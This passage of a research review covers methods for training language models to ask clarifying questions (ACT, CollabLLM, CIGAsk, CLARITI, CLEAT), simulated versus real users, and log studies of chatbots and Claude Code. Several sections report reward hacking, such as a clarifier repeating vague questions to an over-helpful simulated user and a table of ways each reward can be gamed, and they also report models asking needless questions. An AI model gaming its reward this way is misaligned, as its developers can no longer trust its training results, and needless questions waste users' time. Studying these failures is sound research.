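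During training, the model also writes a reply of its own. If it asks a question when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, that reply becomes the rejected example. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the preferred example if that answer is correct and the rejected example if it is wrong. DPO then adjusts the model using these examples.

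One test question, about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019, was "What were the total liabilities of IMFT?" A model trained by imitation gave the 2019 figure, $909. The model trained with ACT asked which year, the simulated user said 2018, and the model correctly answered $1,305.

ACT is meant for situations with few example conversations. The researchers trained Zephyr 7B on 50, 100 or 250 of them and compared ACT with imitation and with ordinary DPO, which simply favoured a larger model's replies over a smaller one's. These are scores out of 100 on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial reports:

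| Training | Choice to ask or answer, 50 examples | Answers after a question, 50 examples | Choice to ask or answer, 250 examples | Answers after a question, 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.0 | 43.5 | 86.9 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.4 | 35.6 | 87.7 | 57.4 |
| ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 | 89.6 | 62.0 |

The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. In a second test, on ambiguous requests to a database, ACT with 250 examples got 52.3 percent right and imitation 51.0 percent. Imitation trained on all 14,000 available conversations reached 63.1 percent, and Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 scored 70.3 percent with ten examples in its prompt. On a third collection, Abg-CoQA, made up of questions about reading passages, ACT gave the best final answers of the trained models but was not consistently the best at deciding whether to ask.

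Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. With 50 examples, contrasting questions with answers raised the score for choosing between asking and answering from 69.0 to 74.8. Adding the model's own replies raised it to 81.4, and simulating the rest of the conversation raised it only slightly further, to 82.2. The simulation had a larger effect on answers given after a question, raising their score from 50.1 to 57.2. As with STaR-GATE, continuing the conversation mostly taught the model how to use the user's reply.

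A later experiment suggests that training on contrasting dialogues helps. Acikgoz and colleagues used DPO to train a model on pairs of dialogues with the same goal. In one dialogue the assistant asked for clarification and succeeded, and in the other it didn't ask and failed. The model completed 45.7 percent of booking tasks, almost as many as one trained with their reinforcement learning method and far more than one trained by imitation (28.8 percent).

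ACT's weakness is that someone has to label when a question is needed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can be wrong, especially when crowdworkers supply them, and that a model trained on them can learn to ask unnecessary questions.

### Estimating the value of any reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do without such labels. For each reply the assistant might give, their system simulates several ways in which the conversation could continue, then averages the results:

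reward of a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success + engagement − penalty for length)

Task success measures how close the final result comes to the user's hidden goal, for instance whether a piece of code passes its tests. A language model scores engagement from 0 to 1. The length penalty represents the user's effort and grows with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1, so both a needless question and a long answer that misses the point reduce the reward. Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so the system simulates only a few turns ahead.

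This is close to the earlier formula for the value of a question, with the possible replies and their probabilities coming from simulation. A question gets a higher reward than an answer only if the simulated conversations that follow it turn out better.

In one case, a user asked for a function to tokenize a text file (split it into words). One reply gave code that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, without being asked. The other asked which method the user wanted and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the scoring included simulated later turns, the question scored much higher.

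The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of task, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They compared the trained model with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask questions.

| Task | Original model | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the target, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
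| Mathematics (problems solved) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5 percent over the instructed model, or between two and four points. Interactivity scores rose by 46 percent, but this is less surprising because the training rewarded engagement. The conversations also became shorter.

On the document task, the researchers varied only the reward. Rewards based on the next one to three turns led to better documents and shorter conversations than rewards based on the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward included length and engagement. This is the most direct evidence among the four methods that looking ahead helps, although training and testing both used a simulated user.

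The model also asked for clarification more often in a setting it had not trained for. On Abg-CoQA, a version trained only on programming asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the original model. But it also did so on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. If one question in ten were ambiguous, then out of 100 questions the trained model would ask for clarification on about five of the ten ambiguous ones and 25 of the 90 clear ones. The original model would do so on about two ambiguous ones and nine clear ones.

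### What people thought of CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each person worked with either the original model, the model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM.

Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people finished 10.4 percent sooner. About 57 percent of people using CollabLLM rated their document as very good, compared with 39 percent of those using the original model. People took longest with the model instructed to ask questions, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Ratings for the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings for the other two rose.

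One participant said that CollabLLM was good at "making you think of things you never thought of", a benefit that the formula for the value of a question leaves out. Another participant complained about having to repeat information they had already given.

The study is good evidence that people can like an assistant trained on simulated conversations, at least for writing. It is weaker evidence about ordinary queries. Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so nobody could take a good first answer and leave. They also chose from a list of topics and were paid, which probably made them more patient than someone with a deadline. No group used an assistant trained on immediate rewards, so the study can't show that accounting for later turns caused the improvement.

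### Later comparisons

The four methods used models of seven or eight billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. More recent papers have used them as baselines. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) tested STaR-GATE and CollabLLM on mathematics, programming and documents. CollabLLM's main task scores were 16.2, 10.2 and 28.0, while STaR-GATE's were 1.8, 8.8 and 7.0. The comparison favors CollabLLM, which was designed for such tasks, whereas STaR-GATE was trained to draw out personal preferences, which help little with tasks like solving equations.

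*CLEAT* (2026) compared its method with ACT and CollabLLM on two benchmarks, using the same small model, Qwen3-4B, for all three. ACT did slightly better than CollabLLM on the first benchmark, and CollabLLM did better on the second. On the first, CLEAT beat the stronger of the two by two to three points in answer accuracy and by eight to nine points in how much it covered of what needed clarifying. On the second, it was 16 points more accurate at judging whether a request needed clarification.

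These margins probably overstate the weakness of the older methods. The researchers trained both on a fixed set of preference pairs, but ACT normally adds the model's own replies as training proceeds. These replies accounted for much of its success on PACIFIC. The best versions of CollabLLM also generated new conversations during training.

### How simulated users differ from people

All these methods assume that a simulated user reacts to a question much as a person would. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) collected conversations with people and with simulated users under nearly identical conditions and found significant differences in behaviour.

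Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison of real and simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people, and then 31 language models, play customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks with the same AI agent. On an index of how closely users resembled the human participants, people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0.

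The simulated users were too polite and gave too much information. Short messages made up 29 percent of people's turns but 1 percent of GPT-4o's. A typical person might ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulated user would give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. When something went wrong, people complained, while the simulated users patiently tried another approach. The agent completed 64 percent of the tasks with people, but up to 78 percent with simulated users.

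This could distort training. If the first message contains everything the assistant needs, it has little reason to ask. If the user answers any question with five useful details, a vague question works as well as a precise one. And if the user never gets annoyed, the only penalty for a needless question is whatever the developer has built into the reward. The first error would make a model ask too little, and the other two would make it ask badly or too much, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

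Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on mathematics problems or documents, then tested whether replacing the people with simulated users would lead to similar ratings of the assistants. With plain simulators, the ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Giving each simulated user a detailed profile of traits such as writing style and how they give feedback raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

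However, Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the same conversations they were trying to reproduce, and a developer training a model for new users doesn't have those conversations. The correlations also apply to averages over groups of conversations, not to individuals. When two people discussed the same document topic with the same assistant, they rated the interaction differently 78.5 percent of the time. A simulator may therefore be good enough to rank assistants but not to predict reliably whether a particular question would help a particular person, which is what these training methods need.

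### Training with more realistic users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant the same way, changing only the model that played the user. In one version, a language model was told to act like a person, which is the usual approach and the one CollabLLM takes. In another, the researchers first trained that model on messages real people had sent to ChatGPT.

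They then tested each assistant with several simulated users, and 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks. The table gives language models' ratings of the conversations, out of 100, and how often people preferred each trained assistant to the original.

| Assistant trained with | Rating with role-playing user | Rating with a new user model based on real messages | Preferred by people |
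|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated user (original) | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 51% |
| User model based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58% |

Training with a role-playing model as the user raised the assistant's rating by 20 points in conversations with that same model, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. Suh and colleagues point out that earlier work, including CollabLLM, used the same kind of simulated user for training and testing, which would not have revealed this problem. Taking first messages from real conversations and giving the role-playing model varied personalities both helped on a separate benchmark, but neither worked as well as training the role-playing model on real messages. Using a larger role-playing model did not help significantly.

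This seems to conflict with CollabLLM's success among human participants, but the two studies differ in important ways. Suh and colleagues used a smaller assistant and rewarded it for quality as judged by language models, without CollabLLM's measure of task success or its penalty for length. Their participants also chose the better of two replies at every turn, and such single-turn preferences may undervalue questions. Suh and colleagues didn't report how often the assistants asked for clarification. The results are a good reason to doubt gains measured only in simulation, but they don't show that CollabLLM's gains with people were illusory.

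User models based on real messages can also perform poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, one such model, UserLM-8B, scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The researchers attribute such specialised models' poor results to difficulty following complicated instructions. Training a model to elicit needs requires a simulated user that writes like a person and sticks to a hidden goal, but existing simulators tend to be better at one than the other. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check the conclusions.

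## Rewarding useful questions and discouraging needless ones

A reward for the final result of a conversation gives every question the same credit. If an assistant asks two pointless questions and one useful one before it succeeds, training makes all three more likely. CollabLLM's length penalty discourages needless questions only through the words they add. Several methods from 2026 instead score the question itself or compare asking it with not asking.

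An assistant has to learn both when to ask and what to ask, and it can learn one without the other. It might respond to every ambiguous request with "Could you tell me more?", asking at the right time but achieving little with the question. It might also know which detail to request but ask so rarely that few users benefit.

### How CIGAsk scores a question

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the two skills separately. Their method, CIGAsk, uses datasets in which every query comes with a correct answer and a label that marks it as ambiguous or clear. The model can put up to three questions to a simulated user, who knows what the query meant, and then answers. It earns:

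reward = score of the final answer + 0.3 × information gain of each question + timing bonus

The answer's score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how closely its words match the correct answer. The information gain is:

information gain = log P(correct answer, given the conversation) − log P(correct answer, given the same conversation without the user's reply)

Both probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. The gain is positive if the reply makes the correct answer more likely and negative if the reply is misleading. Li and colleagues limit it to between −0.5 and 2. Unlike the entropy measure in the molds example, the gain depends only on the probability of the correct answer, not on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong ones.

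The timing bonus is 0.3 if the query is ambiguous and the model asks a question. It is −0.3 if the model fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus.

In one example, a table lists a company's figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" An untrained model asked for more context. The user replied that they were asking about the operating loss carryforward, and the model answered 131,028, which was wrong. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant. The user said 2019, and the model correctly answered 73,260.

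Suppose the frozen model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 without the reply about 2019 and 0.9 with it. The gain is ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10, which adds 0.33 to the reward.

| What the model does | Answer | Gain × 0.3 | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1.63 |
| Asks for more context, then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
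| Answers at once and happens to be right | 1 | – | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Answers at once and is wrong | 0 | – | −0.3 | −0.30 |

If the query had named the year, answering correctly at once would earn 1, and asking a needless question first would earn 0.7.

Training compares five attempts at the same query and favours the better ones, so the differences between the totals matter more than the totals. The bonus gives asking a 0.6 advantage over not asking on an ambiguous query but only a 0.3 disadvantage on a clear one, so it leans towards asking. Training also rescales the information gain separately from the other two parts, so the table shows the direction of the incentives but not their exact strength.

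### Why one reward is not enough

Li and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model without one or both of the added rewards and tested them on PACIFIC, the financial questions from the ACT experiments. Every version still received a reward for its final answer. Scores are out of 100.

| Added rewards | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answers after a question | All answers |
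|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bonus | 87.3% | 26.0% | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| Bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 65.7 | 68.3 |

The model asked reasonably good questions when trained with only the information gain, but it missed most of the ambiguous queries. It had begun this training with a habit of answering directly, and the gain can't reward questions the model never asks. With only the bonus, it asked at about the right times, but its questions helped less because a vague question earns the same bonus as a precise one. This problem was worse in a model with three billion parameters, which asked about as often without the information gain, but its scores after asking fell to nearly zero.

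Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The fall from 87 to 17 percent is much harder to explain by chance.

The full method still asked many needless questions. About 16 percent of the PACIFIC queries are ambiguous, so out of 100 queries the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. When Li and colleagues applied the same rewards to Gemma 2 9B, it asked about 81 percent of the ambiguous queries and only 3 percent of the clear ones, so the rewards evidently can teach a model when to ask but don't always do so.

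The model was also tested on two collections of general-knowledge questions that were not in its training data. It responded with a question to about 6 percent of queries in the first and 9 percent in the second. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that it does not ask too often. But Zhang, Knox and Choi also drew queries from the second collection, NQ-Open, for their experiment, and more than half of their test queries were ambiguous. The 9 percent rate could therefore mean that the model often failed to ask when it should have.

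The reward also depends on which model calculates the probabilities and which simulated user replies. When the model in training scored its own questions instead of the frozen copy scoring them, it asked about only 23 percent of ambiguous queries and its overall score fell to 60.7. A weak simulated user did similar damage. In one case, the simulated user was supposed to want the change from the first quarter to the second, but when the model asked which period it meant, it replied "Fiscal Year 2019". The model's question was sensible, but it could earn little reward with that reply.

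### Comparing the inferred goal before and after

Many requests are for an action, not for a short correct answer that is easy to score. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a written description of the user's goal instead of such an answer in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to assist an agent that handles shop and airline requests. Each time the agent uses a tool, such as one that looks up an order, the clarifier decides whether to ask the user a question.

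To score a question, a language model reads the conversation and tries to infer the goal. The reward is how much more probable the true description becomes:

reward = average log-probability of each token in the goal, after the exchange − the same average before it

In one case, a customer wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers for gray leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. Before the clarifier asks anything, the average log-probability of the goal's tokens is −3.26. If the clarifier asks whether the customer still wants the gray pair, the customer repeats the request, the average falls to −3.32, and the question's reward is about −0.05. If the clarifier asks how the customer wants to pay, the reply includes the gift card number, the average rises to −2.62, and the reward is 0.65. A typical token of the goal is then about 1.9 times as probable as it was before the question.

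Staying silent earns a reward of zero, so a model can learn both when to ask and what to ask from a single number, without labels for ambiguity. However, the reward subtracts nothing for the customer's effort, so a question with even a tiny gain scores higher than silence.

The clarifier soon learned to earn high rewards by repeating questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", because the usual simulated customer responded by revealing the next part of the goal. This did not prepare the clarifier for cases that required a precise question. Deng and colleagues then trained it with a stricter customer that answered vague questions with "No, that's all", and kept the usual customer for testing.

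Average success across five agents rose from 23.6 percent without a clarifier to 27.3 percent with the trained one, which asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger untrained clarifier asked more than twice as many questions, and success was 23.0 percent, slightly lower than with no clarifier. The trained clarifier's improvement is small in absolute terms, amounting to fewer than two of the 115 shop tasks and fewer than three of the 50 airline tasks for each agent.

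Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that a language model judged to be good. The agent used for this comparison succeeded 13.2 percent of the time with that reward, 15.4 percent without any clarifier, and 17.8 percent with the information reward. The judge read the conversation and the questions but no replies, much like a rater comparing single-turn responses. The same agent succeeded only 18 percent of the time when it received the complete goal at the start, so better questions could have raised its success rate only slightly.

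Here the model being trained calculated its own rewards, and they rose steadily, although the same arrangement did very badly in CIGAsk. Freezing the scorer may therefore matter more in some set-ups than in others.

### Asking for what matters and what users know

A question about something important can still fail because the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) designed a reward to address this problem in software repair, where an agent works from a user's bug report.

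To measure which information matters, they first removed different kinds of information from real reports and ran an agent on 700 of the shortened versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. They then used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among several factors, to estimate how much each kind of information contributed. Error details, such as the message the program displayed, received the largest weight, at 0.34, followed by details of how to implement the repair at 0.18 and a description of the correct behaviour at 0.11. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

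A language model judged whether a user could answer a question by comparing the question with the shortened report and the full one. A question counted as answerable if the requested information was only in the full report, redundant if it was already in the shortened one, and unanswerable if it was in neither.

The resulting model, CLARITI, has eight billion parameters and asks all its questions at once, before the agent starts work. Its training applied four checks in order, and a set of questions that failed one received nothing for that check or any later one:

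1. The questions should not ask for information already in the report. Otherwise, after reading that a build failed with exit code 1, the model could ask what the exit code was.
2. They should differ from one another and from questions about other reports, which discourages an all-purpose list.
3. The user should be able to answer them. This discourages questions about the program's internal workings.
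4. They should concern the kinds of information with the largest weights.

The reward was the average of the four scores. Three are shares of the questions asked, and the fourth is an average over those questions, so adding a poor question to a good set tends to lower the reward.

| Who asked | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
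| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI performed about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions, solving only three more of the 250 test tasks. It recovered three quarters of the performance lost to the missing information. About a quarter of its questions were about the error, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's.

Even so, only 37 percent of each model's questions were answerable by this definition, so CLARITI asked roughly one answerable question per task and GPT-5 roughly two. The definition may be too strict, since someone who reports a fault could run a command or take a screenshot when asked.

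Removing the fourth check reduced success to 32.0 percent. Removing the third reduced it to 24.4 percent, hardly better than asking no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this second drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent, which seems too little to explain it.

### Comparing a question with carrying on

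Vijayvargiya and colleagues avoided using the agent's success as the reward because scoring each set of questions would have required a full repair attempt of up to 30 steps. The method in *CLEAT*, from October 2026, does require this kind of extra computation. It returns to the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, and lets the agent continue several times. In some continuations the agent asks about a chosen detail, and in others it continues as it normally would, which may include asking a question of its own.

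value of a question = average result after asking − average result of carrying on

The comparison uses the agent's actual ability at that stage of training, whereas the textbook calculation assumes the agent always makes the best use of a reply. A question's value falls as the agent gets better at managing without it and rises as the agent gets better at using the answer. A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this value so the agent can ask only when the prediction is positive. When the researchers stopped updating the controller as the agent improved, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

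Each estimate is very noisy because it usually comes from two continuations without the question and one or two with it. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time whether or not it asks. If we compared two attempts with the question to two without, the question would still appear to raise or lower the success rate by at least 0.5 in five cases out of eight. The controller has to average out this noise over many conversations.

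On IN3, a benchmark of vague and clear instructions, the trained system asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95 percent of all instructions. Since its overall accuracy was lower than its accuracy on vague instructions, it must have asked needless questions about more than 16 percent of the clear ones.

Other methods trained on the same small model did worse at this judgment. Deng and colleagues' information reward reached 66.7 percent, barely above the untrained model's 65.7 percent, while imitating good examples reached 77.5 percent. These comparisons come from CLEAT's own paper, but the pattern fits the CIGAsk experiment, in which information gain alone did little to improve timing.

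CLEAT can also question a false belief, which makes it one of the few methods here relevant to misstated requests. In one test, a user asks whether "awful huge iron walking sock" or "huge awful iron walking sock" is correct, and wrongly states that adjectives go in order of length. The trained agent questioned the rule, the simulated user accepted the correction, and the agent chose the right phrase. Two other trained models asked questions but did not question the rule, and they chose the wrong phrase. Across the tasks with false premises, CLEAT resolved every mistaken point in 51 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for the untrained model.

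The controller can choose only from a list of up to six specific missing details, and it words every request for missing information as "Could you tell me" followed by the detail. It can learn which detail to request, but not how to draw out a need that isn't on the list.

### How much omitted detail questions recover

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant on requests for images, each with one to 15 details removed. Their reward was the simplest of the group: the share of these hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description. During training, the assistant asked exactly one question per hidden detail, though it wasn't told how many there were.

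With a patient simulated user, the trained assistant recovered 78.2 percent of the hidden details, compared with 27.7 percent for the untrained one. Without asking any questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6 percent and the untrained one 14.8 percent, so training had not made the assistant better at guessing. The assistant was allowed ten questions for a request with ten missing details, so the 78.2 percent result does not show that two or three questions are usually enough.

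This reward trains the assistant in what to ask but not when to stop, because the number of questions is fixed. When the trained assistants could choose when to stop, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Training with simulated users who might quit at any time did not help, even when the assistant was tested with the same kind of user.

Trained questions were also 22 to 37 words longer when the number of questions was fixed. An assistant with a limited number of questions could do better by packing several into one, which may explain some of the gain. When the assistants chose how many questions to ask, the trained ones recovered 45 to 58 points more than the untrained one, but only 6 to 17 points more after adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the exchange. The adjustment may be too severe, because a good question gets a fuller answer.

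The researchers then had 76 people describe a picture they could see, answer as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, and receive an image made from the assistant's final description. People answered 2.8 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and the trained assistant's images were closer to the original. Its rounds were also about a minute and a half shorter on average, although the conversations contained more words. The researchers hadn't removed particular details from these people's requests, so the study can't measure what share of their unstated wishes the questions recovered.

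### What each reward requires and how a model could game it

All of these methods rely on information that the developer has and the assistant lacks.

| Method | What the developer needs in advance | How a model could game the reward |
|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Correct answer, ambiguity label, intended meaning | Ask anything at all when a query looks ambiguous |
| Deng and colleagues | Full description of the goal | Ask vague questions of an over-helpful user, or seek details that don't affect the result |
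| CLARITI | Full report, weights for kinds of information | Ask about a heavily weighted kind of information whether or not this task needs it |
| CLEAT | Hidden goal, a way to score results, repeatable conversations | Exploit quirks of the simulated user or the scoring |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Full specification with a check for each detail | Pack several questions into one |

*InfoPO* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the reply changes the agent's next action, and combines this with a reward for completing the task. Scoring a question this way doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but a change is not necessarily an improvement. A broad question that draws a long reply could change the next action a great deal without obtaining the missing detail. *InfoPO* calls this open-question reward hacking, and checks for it by comparing requests for specific details, such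 as an order number, with openers like "How can I help you today?"

The usual defence against vague questions is a simulated user who refuses to answer them. CIGAsk, for example, instructs its simulated user to reply to a request for more details with "What specifically do you need?" This stops models from using vague questions as a shortcut, but it may also teach them that open questions are useless, even neutral ones about purpose, which these simulated users generally couldn't answer.

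The rewards also take little or no account of the user's time. CIGAsk's penalty for asking about a clear query is the same for one question as for three, and CLEAT counts only the penalties that a particular benchmark imposes.

Open-ended needs are harder still. The manager who asked a colleague to look into the Henderson account had no complete goal, so a developer could not calculate how much more probable a question had made it. If the developer wrote a goal for the manager, the assistant would be rewarded for steering the conversation towards that goal, even if a real manager would have settled on something else. CLEAT needs a score only for the result, which could in principle come from a satisfied user, but it also has to replay the conversation several times from the same point. A real person would remember the earlier attempts and might change their mind because of them.

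Some of the requirements may be avoidable. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the ambiguity labels with an estimate based on how much a model's answers vary across several attempts at the same query. This could work for a query that doesn't specify a year, where the model would assume 2018 in some attempts and 2019 in others. It would probably fail for the programmer who asked for the last three characters of a filename, because the model would give much the same command each time.

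## What real users do when a system asks

In ordinary use, chatbots have rarely asked people to clarify a request, and people have done most of the correcting themselves. The evidence comes from logs of real conversations and experiments in which people answered a system's questions.

### How often chatbots and their users clarify

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied English conversations from three sources. WildChat is a public collection from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. Bing Chat was Microsoft's chatbot, which also ran on OpenAI's models. In MultiWOZ, the third source, a person played the part of the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled every message, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three researchers. The researchers had often disagreed with each other at first about which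 messages were clarifications and which were follow-up questions.

The chatbots clarified in 2 percent of their messages and their users in 6 percent, which is the basis for the paper's headline finding that language models are three times less likely than humans to clarify. This compares assistants with the people they serve, so it doesn't show that a chatbot clarifies less than a person doing the same job. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 percent of their messages.

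Users also made about 16 times as many follow-up requests as the chatbots did, compared with 1.7 times as many when a person played the assistant. Some of that difference is expected, because "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up and only a user would say it. Chatbots and human assistants differed more clearly in how much they wrote. Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their messages, and human assistants did so in 5 percent. A long answer may cover several things the user could have meant, so it can partly replace a clarifying question, but the user has to read it all.

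When the answer was wrong, users restated their request or corrected the chatbot. Shaikh and colleagues report that 5 percent of users' messages were restatements and 18 percent were corrections, though another passage in the paper suggests the two figures may be swapped. With a human assistant, the figures were 4 and 3 percent. Some people gave up and started a new conversation. Among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7 percent of sessions began by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour.

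Users were also more likely to restate or correct something if they had just done so. The chance rose from an initial 12 percent to 30 percent in WildChat, and from 8 to 32 percent in Bing Chat. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, for instance because the chatbot keeps relying on its first answer. But a difficult request or a demanding user would produce the same pattern, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how many later corrections the chatbot would have prevented by asking a question early on.

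Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the opening message alone whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something, or would ask for more. In those cases the assistant was supposed to ask a question first. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that period did so about 2 percent of the time.

The 2 percent figure is probably too harsh. The predictor scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it only weakly indicates when a clarifying question is necessary. One message that supposedly needed clarification was "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people who ask that would be happy with a list of common causes.

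### When a coding agent stops to ask

Agents that work for minutes at a time have more occasion to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but interruptions increased less than questions did.

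New users, with around ten sessions of experience, interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets these differences as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. Nordlie's library users similarly did much of their clarifying while the librarian was already helping.

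The most common reasons for stopping were as follows.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
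| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13 percent of Claude's stops were about a vague or incomplete request, the situation most benchmarks test. The largest group were about a choice of approaches, which an agent often can't offer until it has looked into the problem.

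Some of the 32 percent of interruptions that supplied context or corrections probably included facts that the agent should have asked for, but the study didn't measure how many did, or whether the agent's questions were good. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the reasons itself.

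### What logs leave out

A user who gets a useless answer and leaves produces much the same record as one who got what they wanted. The test built from WildChat counts a message as needing no clarifying question if the user would probably leave or change the subject after it. An assistant that drove people away without a complaint would therefore appear to have understood them.

Even an interruption can be a good sign, as with the programmers who stopped Claude Code because they had enough help. Clicks on search results are also hard to interpret. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) notes that several elements of a results page may satisfy a user, so the share of satisfying clicks does not fully measure satisfaction. The paper looks for signs of dissatisfaction instead and leaves a comprehensive study of satisfaction for later.

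Logs also can't show mistakes the user didn't notice, such as a command that works on "photo.jpg" but will later fail on "photo.jpeg". Because the system decides when to ask, conversations with a question differ in other ways from those without one, as they did in the library chats. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by choosing which users get a question.

### Good and poor questions in web search

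In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people carry out search tasks, such as finding out about Bellevue, Washington, before a holiday there. One group used an ordinary search page. The other also saw a question above the results, with up to five clickable answers. Some questions were good, such as which Bellevue the person was interested in, and others were poor, such as what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

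People could ignore the question and read the results. They clicked an answer to 151 of the 239 good questions (63 percent) but only 76 of the 297 poor ones (26 percent).

| Questions shown | Time per session | Relevant results found | Found per minute | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 s | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.33 |
| One at every search, some of them good | 109 s | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.32 |
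| Only good ones | 90 s | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.65 |
| Only poor ones | 69 s | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.00 |

People who saw only good questions found the most, and found it fastest. Showing a question at every search made people slower than showing none. Ratings of the system's helpfulness differed even more, with 72 percent positive when people saw only good questions and 22 percent when they saw only poor ones.

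The differences in time, results found and satisfaction are suggestive, but Zou and colleagues mark none of them as significant compared with searching without questions. Judging by the percentages, some groups probably contained only about 25 sessions. The second row is also biased, because a long session contains more questions and so is more likely to include a good one.

A separate, larger experiment supports the main finding. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reports that good questions improved people's searches and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm, so people might be better off with no question at all. The two experiments had different results for middling questions, such as whether the person wants information about Bellevue in Nebraska. In the smaller study, of 89 people, those who saw only middling questions rated their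 satisfaction 3.63, about the same as those who saw only good ones.

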